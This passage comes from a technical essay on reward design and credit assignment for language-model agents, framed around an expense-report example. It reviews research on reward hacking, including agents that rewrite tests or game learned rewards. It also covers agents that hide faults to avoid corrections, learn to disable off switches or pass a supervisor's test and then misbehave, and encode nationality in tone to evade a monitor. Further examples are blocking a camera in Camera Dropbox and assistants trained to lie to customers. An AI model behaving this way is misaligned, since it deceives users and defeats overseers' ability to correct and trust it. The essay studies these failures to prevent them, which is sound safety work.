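so a poor paragraph in a good document gets credit for its neighbors. Their method compares eight versions of one paragraph after the same opening text and uses only $r_t$. It raised Qwen3-32B's overall score from 35.85 to 38.84 and did better than GRPO with a whole-document reward. Giving the whole-document version a larger sampling budget didn't close the gap, so noise alone can't explain it.

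However, the same AI model supplied the training rewards and graded the results. A second AI judge ranked the methods in the same order, which gives the result some support, but both judges may share preferences that people don't. Using only $r_t$ also ignores later consequences. If an early paragraph makes later ones harder to write, their lower rewards are part of its effect. In the expense report, nearly all the harm from the misread dates appears after step 6.

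### When step rewards favor a failure

Suppose each approved step earns 0.1 and a successful report earns 1. One attempt succeeds in 10 steps. Another keeps rechecking the same totals, misses the deadline and stops after 30 steps. The reviewer approves each check because it looks reasonable.

| | 10-step success | 30-step failure |
|---|---|---|
| Approved steps | 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 | 30 × 0.1 = 3.0 |
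| Result | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Training on these totals favors the failure. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give the exact condition under which this can't happen. Let $Q_{\text{step}}(h,a)$ be the highest expected total of step rewards the agent can still earn if it takes action $a$ after history $h$, and let $Q_{\text{out}}(h,a)$ be the best expected result it can still reach. Every policy that is best for the step rewards is also best for the result if and only if

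$$\arg\max_a Q_{\text{step}}(h,a) \subseteq \arg\max_a Q_{\text{out}}(h,a) \quad \text{for every history } h .$$

In the example, the condition fails at step 10. Finishing there earns $0.1 + 1 = 1.1$, and rechecking through step 30 earns $21 \times 0.1 = 2.1$.

The condition allows step rewards to be somewhat inaccurate. If the best action leads to acceptance 90% of the time and the next best 70%, their order stays the same as long as every $Q_{\text{step}}$ is within 0.10 of the corresponding $Q_{\text{out}}$. The condition applies to the total reward that follows an action, so a useful step may score badly on its own, such as leaving a page to log in before commenting on it.

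Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, meets the condition by design. The developer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a number that describes how promising the situation looks, and rewards changes in it:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \beta\,\Phi(h_t) - \Phi(h_{t-1}).$$

The discount $\beta$ must match the one used for the return, and $\Phi$ must be zero once the attempt has ended. With $\beta = 1$, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the original reward minus the starting potential. No action can change the starting potential, so the ranking of the actions stays the same.

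To apply this to the example, let the potential be 0.1 for each approved step so far. Every approved step still earns 0.1 until the last one, where the potential drops back to zero:

| | 10-step success | 30-step failure |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before the last | 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 | 29 × 0.1 = 2.9 |
| Drop in potential at the end | −0.9 | −2.9 |
| Result | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0 |

The number of approved steps is a poor measure of progress, even though using it no longer does harm. The estimated chance of acceptance is a better potential. Each step's reward is then the change in that estimate, as in RUDDER, so misreading the dates receives −0.21 and a pointless check receives zero.

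*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls process reward models, which score individual steps, a direct application of potential-based shaping. That is true only if training uses the scores as changes in a potential. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any fixed policy are also safe as step rewards, because their sum over a new policy's attempts equals, on average, how much better the new policy is than the fixed one. Adding up $Q$ values can favor the wrong policy because longer attempts can collect more reward without a better result. An agent whose report has a 90% chance of acceptance would earn 0.9 at every step, for a total of 9 over 10 steps or 27 over 30.

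Wu and colleagues tested their condition on small tasks in which a model pays for clues and then guesses a hidden answer. A model trained on the final result behaved much like the best possible planner. A model rewarded for the immediate value of each clue behaved like a rule that looks only one step ahead. When they gave each action more credit for later progress, the violations of the condition disappeared at a credit discount between 0.90 and 0.95, and the trained models' behavior changed accordingly. A shaped reward kept behavior close to the best planner's throughout. The step rewards came from hand-written formulas, so the experiment doesn't show how closely learned step rewards would meet the condition.

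Shaping also preserves any flaws in the result reward. Suppose a reviewer objects to the dropped receipts and the developer lowers the potential at step 22. If the user then accepts the report, the potential's return to zero at the end cancels the penalty, so dropping receipts doesn't lower the total reward. Shaping therefore suits step judgments that predict the result. A judgment that adds a requirement the result reward doesn't measure has to change the total reward.

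### Where an agent's step labels come from

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, argue that an agent's actions can't just be marked right or wrong, since a web agent that clicks the wrong button can immediately go back. They therefore score each step by how likely it makes success and how much it improves on the previous step. The labels come from the final result, passed backward through the model's own estimates of later steps, so no person has to judge individual steps.

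With Qwen2.5-3B, Xi and colleagues used the scores to search among possible actions, keeping eight candidates at a time and trying eight continuations of each. The search reached 76.0 on WebShop and 56.7 on a crafting game, compared with 57.0 and 43.3 for a reward model that scores only results.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) had earlier used the name AgentPRM for a different method, which labels an action with the average return of all recorded attempts that took it in the same state. Over three rounds of training, the success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld's household tasks rose from 64.9% to 88.1%. The method compares two actions from the same state and never sums scores along an attempt, so it avoids the problem with summed $Q$ values.

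Such labels can be rough. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes methods that run several continuations from a step and use the share that succeed as the step's label. Xi and colleagues describe a cruder version that labels a step 1 if any continuation succeeds. With eight continuations, reading the dates month-first would be labeled 1 in 57% of cases ($1 - 0.9^8$), although it ruins nine reports in ten. *BioPRM* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that developers can also derive implicit step rewards from labels of results alone.

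A program can sometimes check a step without a learned judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) borrows an idea from software engineering, in which each operation declares the type of output it must return and a program checks the output against that type. For the expense report, a similar check could test whether the table has as many rows as the folder has files.

These labels can all look like process supervision, but they treat the dropped receipts very differently if users accept such reports as readily as complete ones:

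| Source of the label | Example | Label for dropping the receipts |
|---|---|---|
| A person judges the step | Lightman and colleagues | Bad, if the reviewer opens the folder |
| The result, copied to every step | The outcome-trained reward model of Uesato and colleagues | Good whenever the user accepts |
| Average return after the action | Choudhury | No worse than listing them |
| The result, passed back through later estimates | Xi and colleagues | No worse than listing them |
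| A program checks the output | *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* | Bad, if the rule counts rows |

The labels in the three middle rows can show which steps lead to acceptance, but they aren't actual judgments of the steps, because they all come from the user's verdict on the result.

### How agents game each signal

Choudhury measured how an agent gamed a learned step reward. In one run, with a reward model trained on 10,000 attempts, the agent's success rate began to fall after 400 training steps, from 82% to 70%, while its learned reward kept rising. Choudhury tried to detect this by training several reward models on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose together. The labels came from real task results, so the problem was the model's poor predictions for behavior that was rare in its training data. *VeriGate* (2026) gives the same reason for not using learned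 step reward models as the main reward. Choudhury's run doesn't support the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that step-level reward models are harder to hack than outcome models. Summed step rewards also let an agent gain by setting up later approvals several steps in advance.

Checks of results also have loopholes. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which a substantial share of reported solutions to SWE-bench's software issues reflected weak tests or leaked training data rather than real fixes. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe coding agents that rewrite the tests, and note that a flawed check can give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. No study here measured the gaming of both step rewards and result rewards on the same tasks, so the evidence doesn't show which is safer in general.

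Chen and colleagues also warn about using similar step signals for training and evaluation. If a tidy table counts as progress in both, an agent that tidies tables without reading the receipts will appear to improve. At least part of the evaluation should use a judgment that was not used in training.

### Matching the signal to the correction

If a user writes "you read 3 April as 4 March", the correction identifies a specific step, so the developer can lower the probability of the month-first reading at step 6 and leave the other steps alone. If users sometimes accept reports with this fault, the penalty should count toward the total reward, because shaping would cancel it out. Penalizing named faults is also safer than rewarding every step nobody criticized, which would encourage the agent to add unnecessary steps. The developer still needs to reward the result, since an agent that is only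 penalized for faults does best by doing nothing.

"Redo this" rejects only the result, so it should enter training as a reward for the result. The developer can spread that reward over the steps with estimated advantages or a shaped reward, but shouldn't treat the resulting numbers as the user's opinion of each step. "March is wrong" should also enter training as a reward for the result until someone traces the error back to step 6.

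Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of the result exists, and process feedback otherwise. For an expense report, the user's acceptance is easy to collect but is an incomplete measure. The developer with 400 judgments could therefore collect acceptances and rejections from users and save the 400 judgments for full audits that mark every fault.

The developer can choose which reports to audit the way Lightman and colleagues chose which solutions to label. They mostly selected solutions that their reward model rated highly but that had wrong answers, and estimated that this made each label worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. The equivalent here is a rejected expense report that the step judge rated as sound. The developer should also audit some accepted reports, because most dropped receipts occur in those.

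## Keeping agents from learning to steer the corrections they receive

Penalizing an agent for corrections also rewards it for hiding its faults or delaying their discovery. If training also assigns the penalty to earlier steps, that incentive applies to every step that affects whether the user complains.

Suppose the expense agent has already misread the dates and is deciding, at step 33, how to present the totals. If it shows them by month, as the user asked, the user complains about 90% of the reports. If it shows a single total for the year, which the misread dates don't change, the user complains about 30%, mostly because the months are missing. With a penalty of 1 for each complaint, the expected reward is −0.9 for the monthly layout and −0.3 for the yearly total, so training favors the yearly total. More accurate credit assignment wouldn't help, because the yearly total does prevent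 complaints. Similarly, Cursor's model learned to make invalid tool calls to avoid a bad score.

### Learning to ignore an override or to prevent it

A stop or a takeover replaces the agent's chosen action with someone else's. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked which learning methods are safely interruptible, meaning that being interrupted during training doesn't teach the agent to prevent or seek interruptions. Q-learning is safely interruptible, but Sarsa, a closely related method, must be modified first.

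*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to any change in an agent's actions. Its modified-action decision process adds a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ takes place in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Without interference, this probability is $\pi(a \mid s)$. Because the function can depend on the whole policy, it also covers a supervisor who tests the agent before letting it act.

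In their example, the agent starts in a state called Choice and picks either a simulated task (Sim) or the real one (Real), with a 10% chance of ending up in the other. Both tasks contain a flaw that the agent can exploit for an extra point:

| State | Complete the task | Exploit the flaw | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Real | 2 | 3 | −3 |

When the agent reaches Real, the supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in Sim. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor replaces the agent's action in Real with Abort.

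The learning methods differ in how they value reaching Real. The calculations below ignore discounting.

- **Q-learning** values a state by its best action, $Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, whatever actually happened there. Real therefore counts as 3. Choosing it is worth $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 2.8$, compared with $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.2$ for Sim. The penalty of 3 goes on record under Abort, the action that took place, so it never lowers the value of exploiting the flaw.
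- **Virtual Sarsa** replaces the maximum with the value of the action the policy would have chosen next. Once the policy settles on the highest-valued actions, this gives the same answer as Q-learning.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the action that actually came next. For an agent that exploits the flaw in Sim, reaching Real means Abort, so choosing Real is worth $0.9 \times (-3) + 0.1 \times 1 = -2.6$ and choosing Sim is worth $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-3) = 0.6$.
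- **Direct policy search** tries whole policies and keeps the one that earns the most. Behaving well in Sim and exploiting the flaw in Real earns $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 0 = 2.7$. Completing the task in both places earns only 1.8.

| Method | Choice | In Sim | In Real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit (overridden) | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Sim | Exploit | Exploit (overridden) | 0.6 |
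| Direct policy search | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

Langlois and Everitt trained agents with each method 100 times, using an evolution strategy for direct search, and each method produced the same policy every time. Empirical Sarsa learned to stay away from the supervisor, and direct search learned to pass the supervisor's test and misbehave afterward. Q-learning received the least reward, but they consider its behavior arguably the best outcome, because the supervisor can see from its repeated failed attempts that the reward has a flaw.

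The methods split the same way in a grid world with an off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, though individual virtual Sarsa runs fluctuated. The other two learned to disable it. But ignoring changes to its actions harms an agent when those changes are damage. In another grid world, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank it, and the other two avoided it. A developer can change this by recording the action the agent chose instead of the one that took place. The randomness then counts as part of the environment, and Q-learning takes it into account.

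GRPO scores an attempt by what happened, including any overrides. If a stop leads to a low score, the steps before it are penalized too, so the agent has a reason to prevent stops. If training ignores the stop, the agent loses that reason but also learns nothing from the user's objection. The proofs for Q-learning assume that the agent tries every action in every state repeatedly, which no language-model agent does.

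### Rating an action the agent did not take

Approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful a step is likely to be, made without seeing what the step led to. The agent may still be able to influence the overseer. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to prevent this in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*.

Suppose the expense agent can ask about an ambiguous date, which the user would rate 6, or send a flattering message, which the user would rate 2. The flattery also puts the user in a good mood, which adds 5 to the next rating, whatever that rating is about. Ordinary training credits the question with 6 and the flattery with 7 (2 plus 5), so the agent learns to flatter.

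Decoupled approval draws two actions independently from the policy. The agent carries out one of them, $a$, and the user rates the other, $k$. Training uses the rating only to update the probability of $k$. If the agent flatters half the time, the good mood adds 2.5 on average to every rating, so the question gets 8.5 and the flattery 4.5. The difference is 4, as it should be. In general, if $\delta(s,k)$ is the honest rating and $c$ is the distortion caused by $a$, the average update is

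$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions must sum to one, so the distortion drops out.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a 3D game in which an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores its feedback, and the agent can push the blocks.

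| Training | Attempts with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which the agent can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The penalty for tampering backfired. The agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of attempts it tampered without setting off the detector. The agent trained on approval of the action taken did much better. It still tampered when a block lay on its way to the apples, but it didn't go out of its way to reach one, because training counted only the approval of the current step.

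The guarantee holds only if the distortion is the same for every action the user might rate. If the message persuades the user that flattery in particular is helpful, the proof no longer applies. The experiment also used a program that knew the game accurately instead of a person, and people may struggle to judge actions that nobody took. Decoupling also can't be added to a correction after the fact, because a correction like "March is wrong" is always about something the agent did.

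### MONA: one step at a time, with approval for the future

*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), focuses on multi-step reward hacks. These are undesired strategies that earn a high return and require at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

An ordinary agent chooses the action with the best immediate reward plus expected future rewards:

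$$\arg\max_a \Big( r^I(s_t,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k>t} \gamma^{k-t}\, r^I(s_k,a_k)\Big] \Big).$$

MONA replaces the future rewards with an overseer's approval:

$$\arg\max_a \big( r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a) \big).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may think as far ahead as they like, but may not look at what the action led to. At step 33 of the expense report, a reviewer who knows that the user asked for monthly totals would approve the monthly layout. A later complaint from the user would not change that step's score.

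Farquhar and colleagues state the effect as a theorem about incentives. Draw an arrow from each cause to its effect. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that training counts for the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning such paths reach every later state and reward:

$$a_t \to s_{t+1} \to s_{t+2} \to \cdots \to s_k \to r_k .$$

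Under MONA, the only rewards that count for an action are its immediate reward and its approval. The agent therefore has an incentive to control those two rewards and the action's immediate result, but nothing after that. The action still affects later states, but those states don't affect either reward.

Even when the theorem holds, the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. The theorem also doesn't rule out multi-step hacks. The agent might set one up by accident because the first step looked useful to the overseer, or a goal from earlier training might lead it to hack anyway.

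An agent trained on approval can become more skilled than its overseer. If the approval an action receives equals the true value of taking it and then following some existing policy, choosing the most approved action does at least as well as that policy. For example, an overseer who correctly predicts how each way of reading the dates affects acceptance would teach the expense agent to read them day-first every time, raising acceptance from 31% to 80%.

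### Three experiments with the same feedback

In the first two experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash performed two-step tasks. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, but ordinary training also credited the first step with the second step's reward.

In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent responded to a sorting problem by repeating one test ten times, using an already sorted list, and writing a program that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more reward but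 did worse on separate, thorough tests. The setting is somewhat artificial because Farquhar and colleagues told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave it room to improve.

In the loan task, the model summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone whether to lend. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average without using nationality is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The ordinary agent scored higher than that while hardly ever triggering the monitor. It had learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more critically for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and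 changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

The monitor was probably not the reason the ordinary agent hid the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward so that mentioning nationality earned points, and the agent still encoded nationality in the tone. They think the original model already tended not to mention it.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns a point for each box it pushes into the hole, and a camera ends the attempt when it sees a box go in. The developer wants one box in the hole. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both and earn two points. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the results from the public data:

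| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, so an agent that counts only the reward from one step has no reason to do it. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from an agent that always cheated, and the agent learned to stop. But the approval in these runs came from a policy that already did the task perfectly. The results show that the incentive works as the theorem predicts, but not that a real overseer could supply approval that good.

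### Why the hack returns when approval uses results

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the overseer's predictions by observing what happened after the agent wrote its summary. A frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the summary's approval. The agent learned to signal nationality again, even though it still optimized only one step.

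The frozen model couldn't learn to cooperate, but it didn't need to, because it rejected the applicant after reading a critical summary, as most readers would. This created a causal path from the summary, through the decision, to a reward credited to the summary. Shortening the agent's horizon had no effect because the approval had reintroduced the future reward.

Farquhar and colleagues list ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

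| How the overseer reaches a judgment | What the agent can still learn |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help them finish the task themselves | Steps that the overseer would know how to follow up |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | Steps whose purpose the overseer can see |
| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the predictor foresees but doesn't point out |
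| Finishes the task in the agent's place and looks at the result | Hacks that the agent can nudge the overseer into completing |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Hacks that work in the simulator |
| Has the agent finish the task for real | Everything that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach |

They leave measuring how safety changes along this list to others. FACT, which restores a video project and has a frozen copy of the agent finish it, belongs near the bottom of the list.

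A delayed correction can depend on everything the agent did before it, including how the agent presented its results. In the example, the user wrote "March is wrong" only after seeing the finished totals. If training assigns that correction to step 6, the agent learns to read dates correctly. But the same rule applied at step 33 rewards showing a yearly total. Tracing the fault to step 6 and penalizing only that step removes this reward in this attempt, but not in general, because an agent that shows yearly totals gets fewer complaints that anyone could trace.

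### Using corrections to improve the overseer's forecasts

When a user says "March is wrong" about a report, a developer can learn from the correction without changing the score of the attempt that produced the report. The overseer traces the error to the dates, concludes that reading a date like 03/04 without checking its format is risky, and withholds approval from that step in future attempts. The agent never receives a reward that depends on whether the user complained.

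The user asked for months, so at step 33 this overseer still has no reason to approve a yearly total, even though it would have prevented a complaint.

That protection disappears if the developer trains a model to predict complaints and uses its predictions as approval. The model would learn that yearly totals draw complaints 30% of the time and monthly totals 90%, so the yearly total would get higher approval. The agent's old incentive would return after one more round of training. Farquhar and colleagues describe the same danger with a prediction market in the loan task. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, expect a high score and bet accordingly, and the overseer would approve the summary without learning why it scored well.

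The forecasts should therefore predict what a fully informed reviewer would think of the step, which a developer can learn from complete audits. It also helps to make the overseer state a reason that someone can check, because "users complain less" would then be easy to recognize as a poor reason to leave out the months.

Heath came closest to testing this idea by training two simple classifiers on recorded Camera Dropbox attempts. One predicted intended behavior, the other predicted hacking, and the difference between their predictions served as approval. With the best version, the agent never hacked but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval.

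The absence of hacking is weak evidence, because the agent could hardly push one box into the hole, let alone cheat by pushing in two. Heath notes that it trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and that most settings had only one run. The classifiers also needed examples of hacking to learn from, which a developer won't have for a fault that nobody has noticed.

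### The case for showing people the consequences first

When people approve an agent's actions without seeing the results, they have to predict those results, and the agent can distort their predictions. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should instead see the consequences of the agent's advice before they rate it.

Their argument separates two ways of valuing a conversation with an AI adviser. Let $z$ be the person's state of mind afterward, and let $U(s,z)$ be how well things will turn out if the world is in state $s$. The foresight value and the hindsight value are

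$$V_{\text{fore}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hind}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\big[U(s,z)\big].$$

The first formula uses the person's belief $b$ about the world, which the adviser can change by talking. The second uses a model of the world, $P_W$, in which the adviser's claims don't count as evidence. The person's state of mind matters in the second formula only because it affects what they do next.

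Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Buying the cheapest suitable set is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the assistant falsely says that a set is 8K and the customer is 90% sure this is true, the customer expects the purchase to be worth $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. An assistant trained on that estimate learns to lie. In hindsight the purchase is worth −1, so the honest answer is better because it leads to no purchase, which is worth 0.

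In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates what the customer buys and whether it meets the customer's requirement. An evaluator then rates the conversation without having to wait for real consequences. Liang and colleagues trained assistants this way, using Llama 3.1 70B to simulate the customer, the evaluator and the world. They then tested assistants with 200 people, who shopped for assigned requirements, rated the service, learned whether their purchase was suitable, and rated the service again.

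| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers: actual benefit | −0.71 | +0.18 |
| People: first rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: actual benefit | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| People: decisions regretted | 64% | 23% |

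The simulated and human results come from different models and training methods, so only the two columns can be compared with each other. In both sets of results, training on immediate ratings left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. People first rated the two assistants almost the same, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have seen no problem.

The simulation didn't have to be very accurate. When the assistant's own, much smaller model simulated the consequences, the benefit to simulated customers fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that errors in the simulation don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting its answers. However, the training used no real person's judgment, and the simulated consequences covered little more than whether one stated requirement was met.

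### Which failures each approach prevents

Farquhar and colleagues reply that RLHS deals with a single-step hack, the pleasing but false answer, and that feedback based on consequences allows multi-step hacks, as in their own loan result. They expect it to be safer for future, more capable systems to use foresight and to address false answers with other methods, such as helping overseers check claims.

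The experiments don't settle the dispute because they tested different situations. In the shop, the assistant did nothing after the purchase, so it had no later step at which to exploit an earlier one. In the MONA tasks, no overseer had to resist a persuasive lie. Three behaviors in the expense report show how the two kinds of feedback differ:

| What the agent does | Approval without results, one step at a time | Ratings after the consequences, charged to all steps |
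|---|---|---|
| Writes "all receipts are included" although 12 are missing | Rewarded if the reviewer believes it | Penalized if the consequences reveal the missing receipts |
| Shows a yearly total, which hides the misread dates | Rewarded only if the reviewer sees a good reason for it | Rewarded if the consequences don't reveal the wrong dates |
| Drops the 12 receipts at step 22 | Penalized if the reviewer compares the table with the folder | Penalized if the consequences include the unpaid expenses |

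Neither approach helps with facts that the judge never sees, which is the problem that Lang and colleagues analyzed.

A developer could combine the two by showing evaluators the consequences before they rate the agent's final message, and using that rating to reward only the message. The reward for earlier steps would come from the approval of a reviewer who hasn't seen the result. The agent would then lose reward for false claims in its final message and gain none from earlier steps that make those claims harder to check. Neither paper tested this combination. It would also need a separate check on the simulated consequences, since the simulation could also omit the 12 receipts the agent dropped at step 22.

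### What the agent can no longer learn

An agent that earns credit only for steps an overseer approves can't discover good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and only later recognized it as brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it.

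In an office, the lost strategies may be more ordinary. Suppose the expense agent sometimes opens last year's reports before reading any receipts, and its new reports are better when it does because the old ones show the user's preferred date format. An agent trained with standard reinforcement learning would learn to do this from the results. Under MONA, the agent gets no credit for this step until a reviewer works out why it helps.

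MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, an agent could write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. Dropping the receipts at step 22 is one action, and MONA will reward it if the reviewer approves it.

The developer decides how much counts as one step. If the expense agent hands all the sorting to a second agent and the reviewer judges only the handover, dozens of actions count as a single step, which could contain a hack. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making a step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. A developer can also let the agent optimize for the rewards of the next few steps. In Camera Dropbox, this made up for inaccurate approval, but the agent also cheated more often with a longer horizon. The horizon could be longer when cheating took more steps to set up, but this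 is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows in advance how many steps the shortest hack needs.

For the systems of 2025, Farquhar and colleagues preferred better monitoring to MONA. They warned against using the monitor's verdicts as a training reward, since an agent could learn to evade the monitor, as the apple-collecting agent did. MONA becomes more useful as the final judgment becomes less reliable. For expense reports, that suggests treating audits and user reactions differently. A full audit measures the result well, and if the agent can't influence the auditor, a developer can use the findings to reward or penalize earlier steps with fairly little risk. A user's complaint or silence depends much more on how the agent presents its work, so it is safer to use these reactions to decide which reports to audit and what reviewers should look for.

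## Testing whether the training taught the intended objective

Suppose a developer trains the expense agent on corrections, and complaints fall by half. The agent may be making fewer mistakes or hiding them better, so the developer needs other evidence to tell which. The first check below requires no training, and the last ones require an agent in use.

### Planting faults at known steps

The first check is whether blame falls on the right steps. Developers can test this with planted faults, like those in Who&When Pro and *AgenTracer* (2025), because they then know which step is faulty.

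For the expense report, the developer would corrupt a date at a chosen step, have someone object after step 40, and record what share of the total blame the method gives to the corrupted step. Repeating this at different steps shows how accuracy changes with distance. Here are the shares for two rules that ignore what the agent did:

| Corrupted step | Steps before the correction | Equal credit | Fading trace ($\lambda = 0.95$) |
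|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 4 | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| 26 | 14 | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 6 | 34 | 2.5% | 1.0% |

The fading trace beats equal credit only for faults in the last 17 steps, so a test with mostly late faults would make it look better than it is. If the developer plants faults equally often at all 40 steps, any rule based on position alone gives the faulty step an average of 2.5% of the credit, because its 40 shares add up to one. A method has to beat that figure to show it uses the content of the steps. Naagarajan and Streif point out that the best original result on one part of Who&When was worse than always naming the last step, which is a rule based on position alone.

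Some corrupted runs would have failed anyway. If users reject 20% of reports with correct dates and 90% of those with misread dates, as many as 22% of the rejected corrupted runs (0.20/0.90) may have failed for reasons other than the planted fault. *ReplayRCA* (2026) controls for this kind of chance effect by having the agent repeat its original action from the same restored state and continue from there.

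The developer should also plant faults in pairs. *VERSE* (2026) planted 15 kinds of fault in 297 successful runs, and two faults together turned 81.0% of runs into failures, more than either did alone. Planting both the misread dates and the dropped receipts would expose a method that stops searching for faults after finding one that explains the complaint.

Finding roughly where a fault occurred is less useful for training than for debugging. *FALAT* (2026) finds the exact step in 29.1% of one set of failures and usually comes close in the others. A programmer can check the nearby steps, but if training penalizes step 7 for a fault at step 6, it discourages a sound step.

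Planted faults can be easier to find than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested a classifier that reads each turn without the rest of the run. On a benchmark that mixes both kinds of failure, the classifier tied with GPT-4.1 only because its better results on planted errors offset its worse results on natural ones. A developer should therefore report the two separately. *My FAULT* (2026) compared its method with an independent AI judge on natural failures. The step that the method penalized most was also the one the judge blamed in 82 of 300 runs. That is better than chance, but the judge may be wrong too.

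### Retraining on damaged corrections

Accurate blame doesn't guarantee that the agent learns from the content of the corrections. Its scores may rise only because it gets more practice. To check this, the developer trains the agent again with damaged corrections. One version moves each correction to a neighboring segment, which preserves its content but not its timing. Another shuffles corrections among attempts, so the number of complaints stays the same but they no longer relate to the agent's work. A third reverses the corrections so that complaints count as praise, which should make the agent worse.

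The share of the gain that survives shuffling is

$$\frac{S_{\text{shuffled}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{aligned}} - S_{\text{none}}},$$

where $S$ is the score on finished tasks and "none" means training without corrections. If the share is close to 1, the method isn't using the corrections' content. In the FACA experiments by Zhao and colleagues, none of the gain survived. In Ding's AgentHER experiment, relabeling with random instructions kept 2.6 of the 8.7 points, or 30%. Each version needs several training runs, because chance alone can move a score by a point or more.

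This check doesn't distinguish good lessons from bad ones. An agent might learn from "March is wrong" to show only yearly totals. That lesson depends on the complaint's content, so shuffling the complaints would remove it, just as it would remove a good one. The task score must therefore come from something other than complaints.

### Comparing with a judgment the training never used

For the expense agent, that could be full audits whose results nobody uses to train the agent or choose between versions of it. The developer then compares the users' acceptance rate with the audit pass rate. If acceptance rises and the pass rate doesn't, the agent has become better at getting reports accepted but not at writing correct ones.

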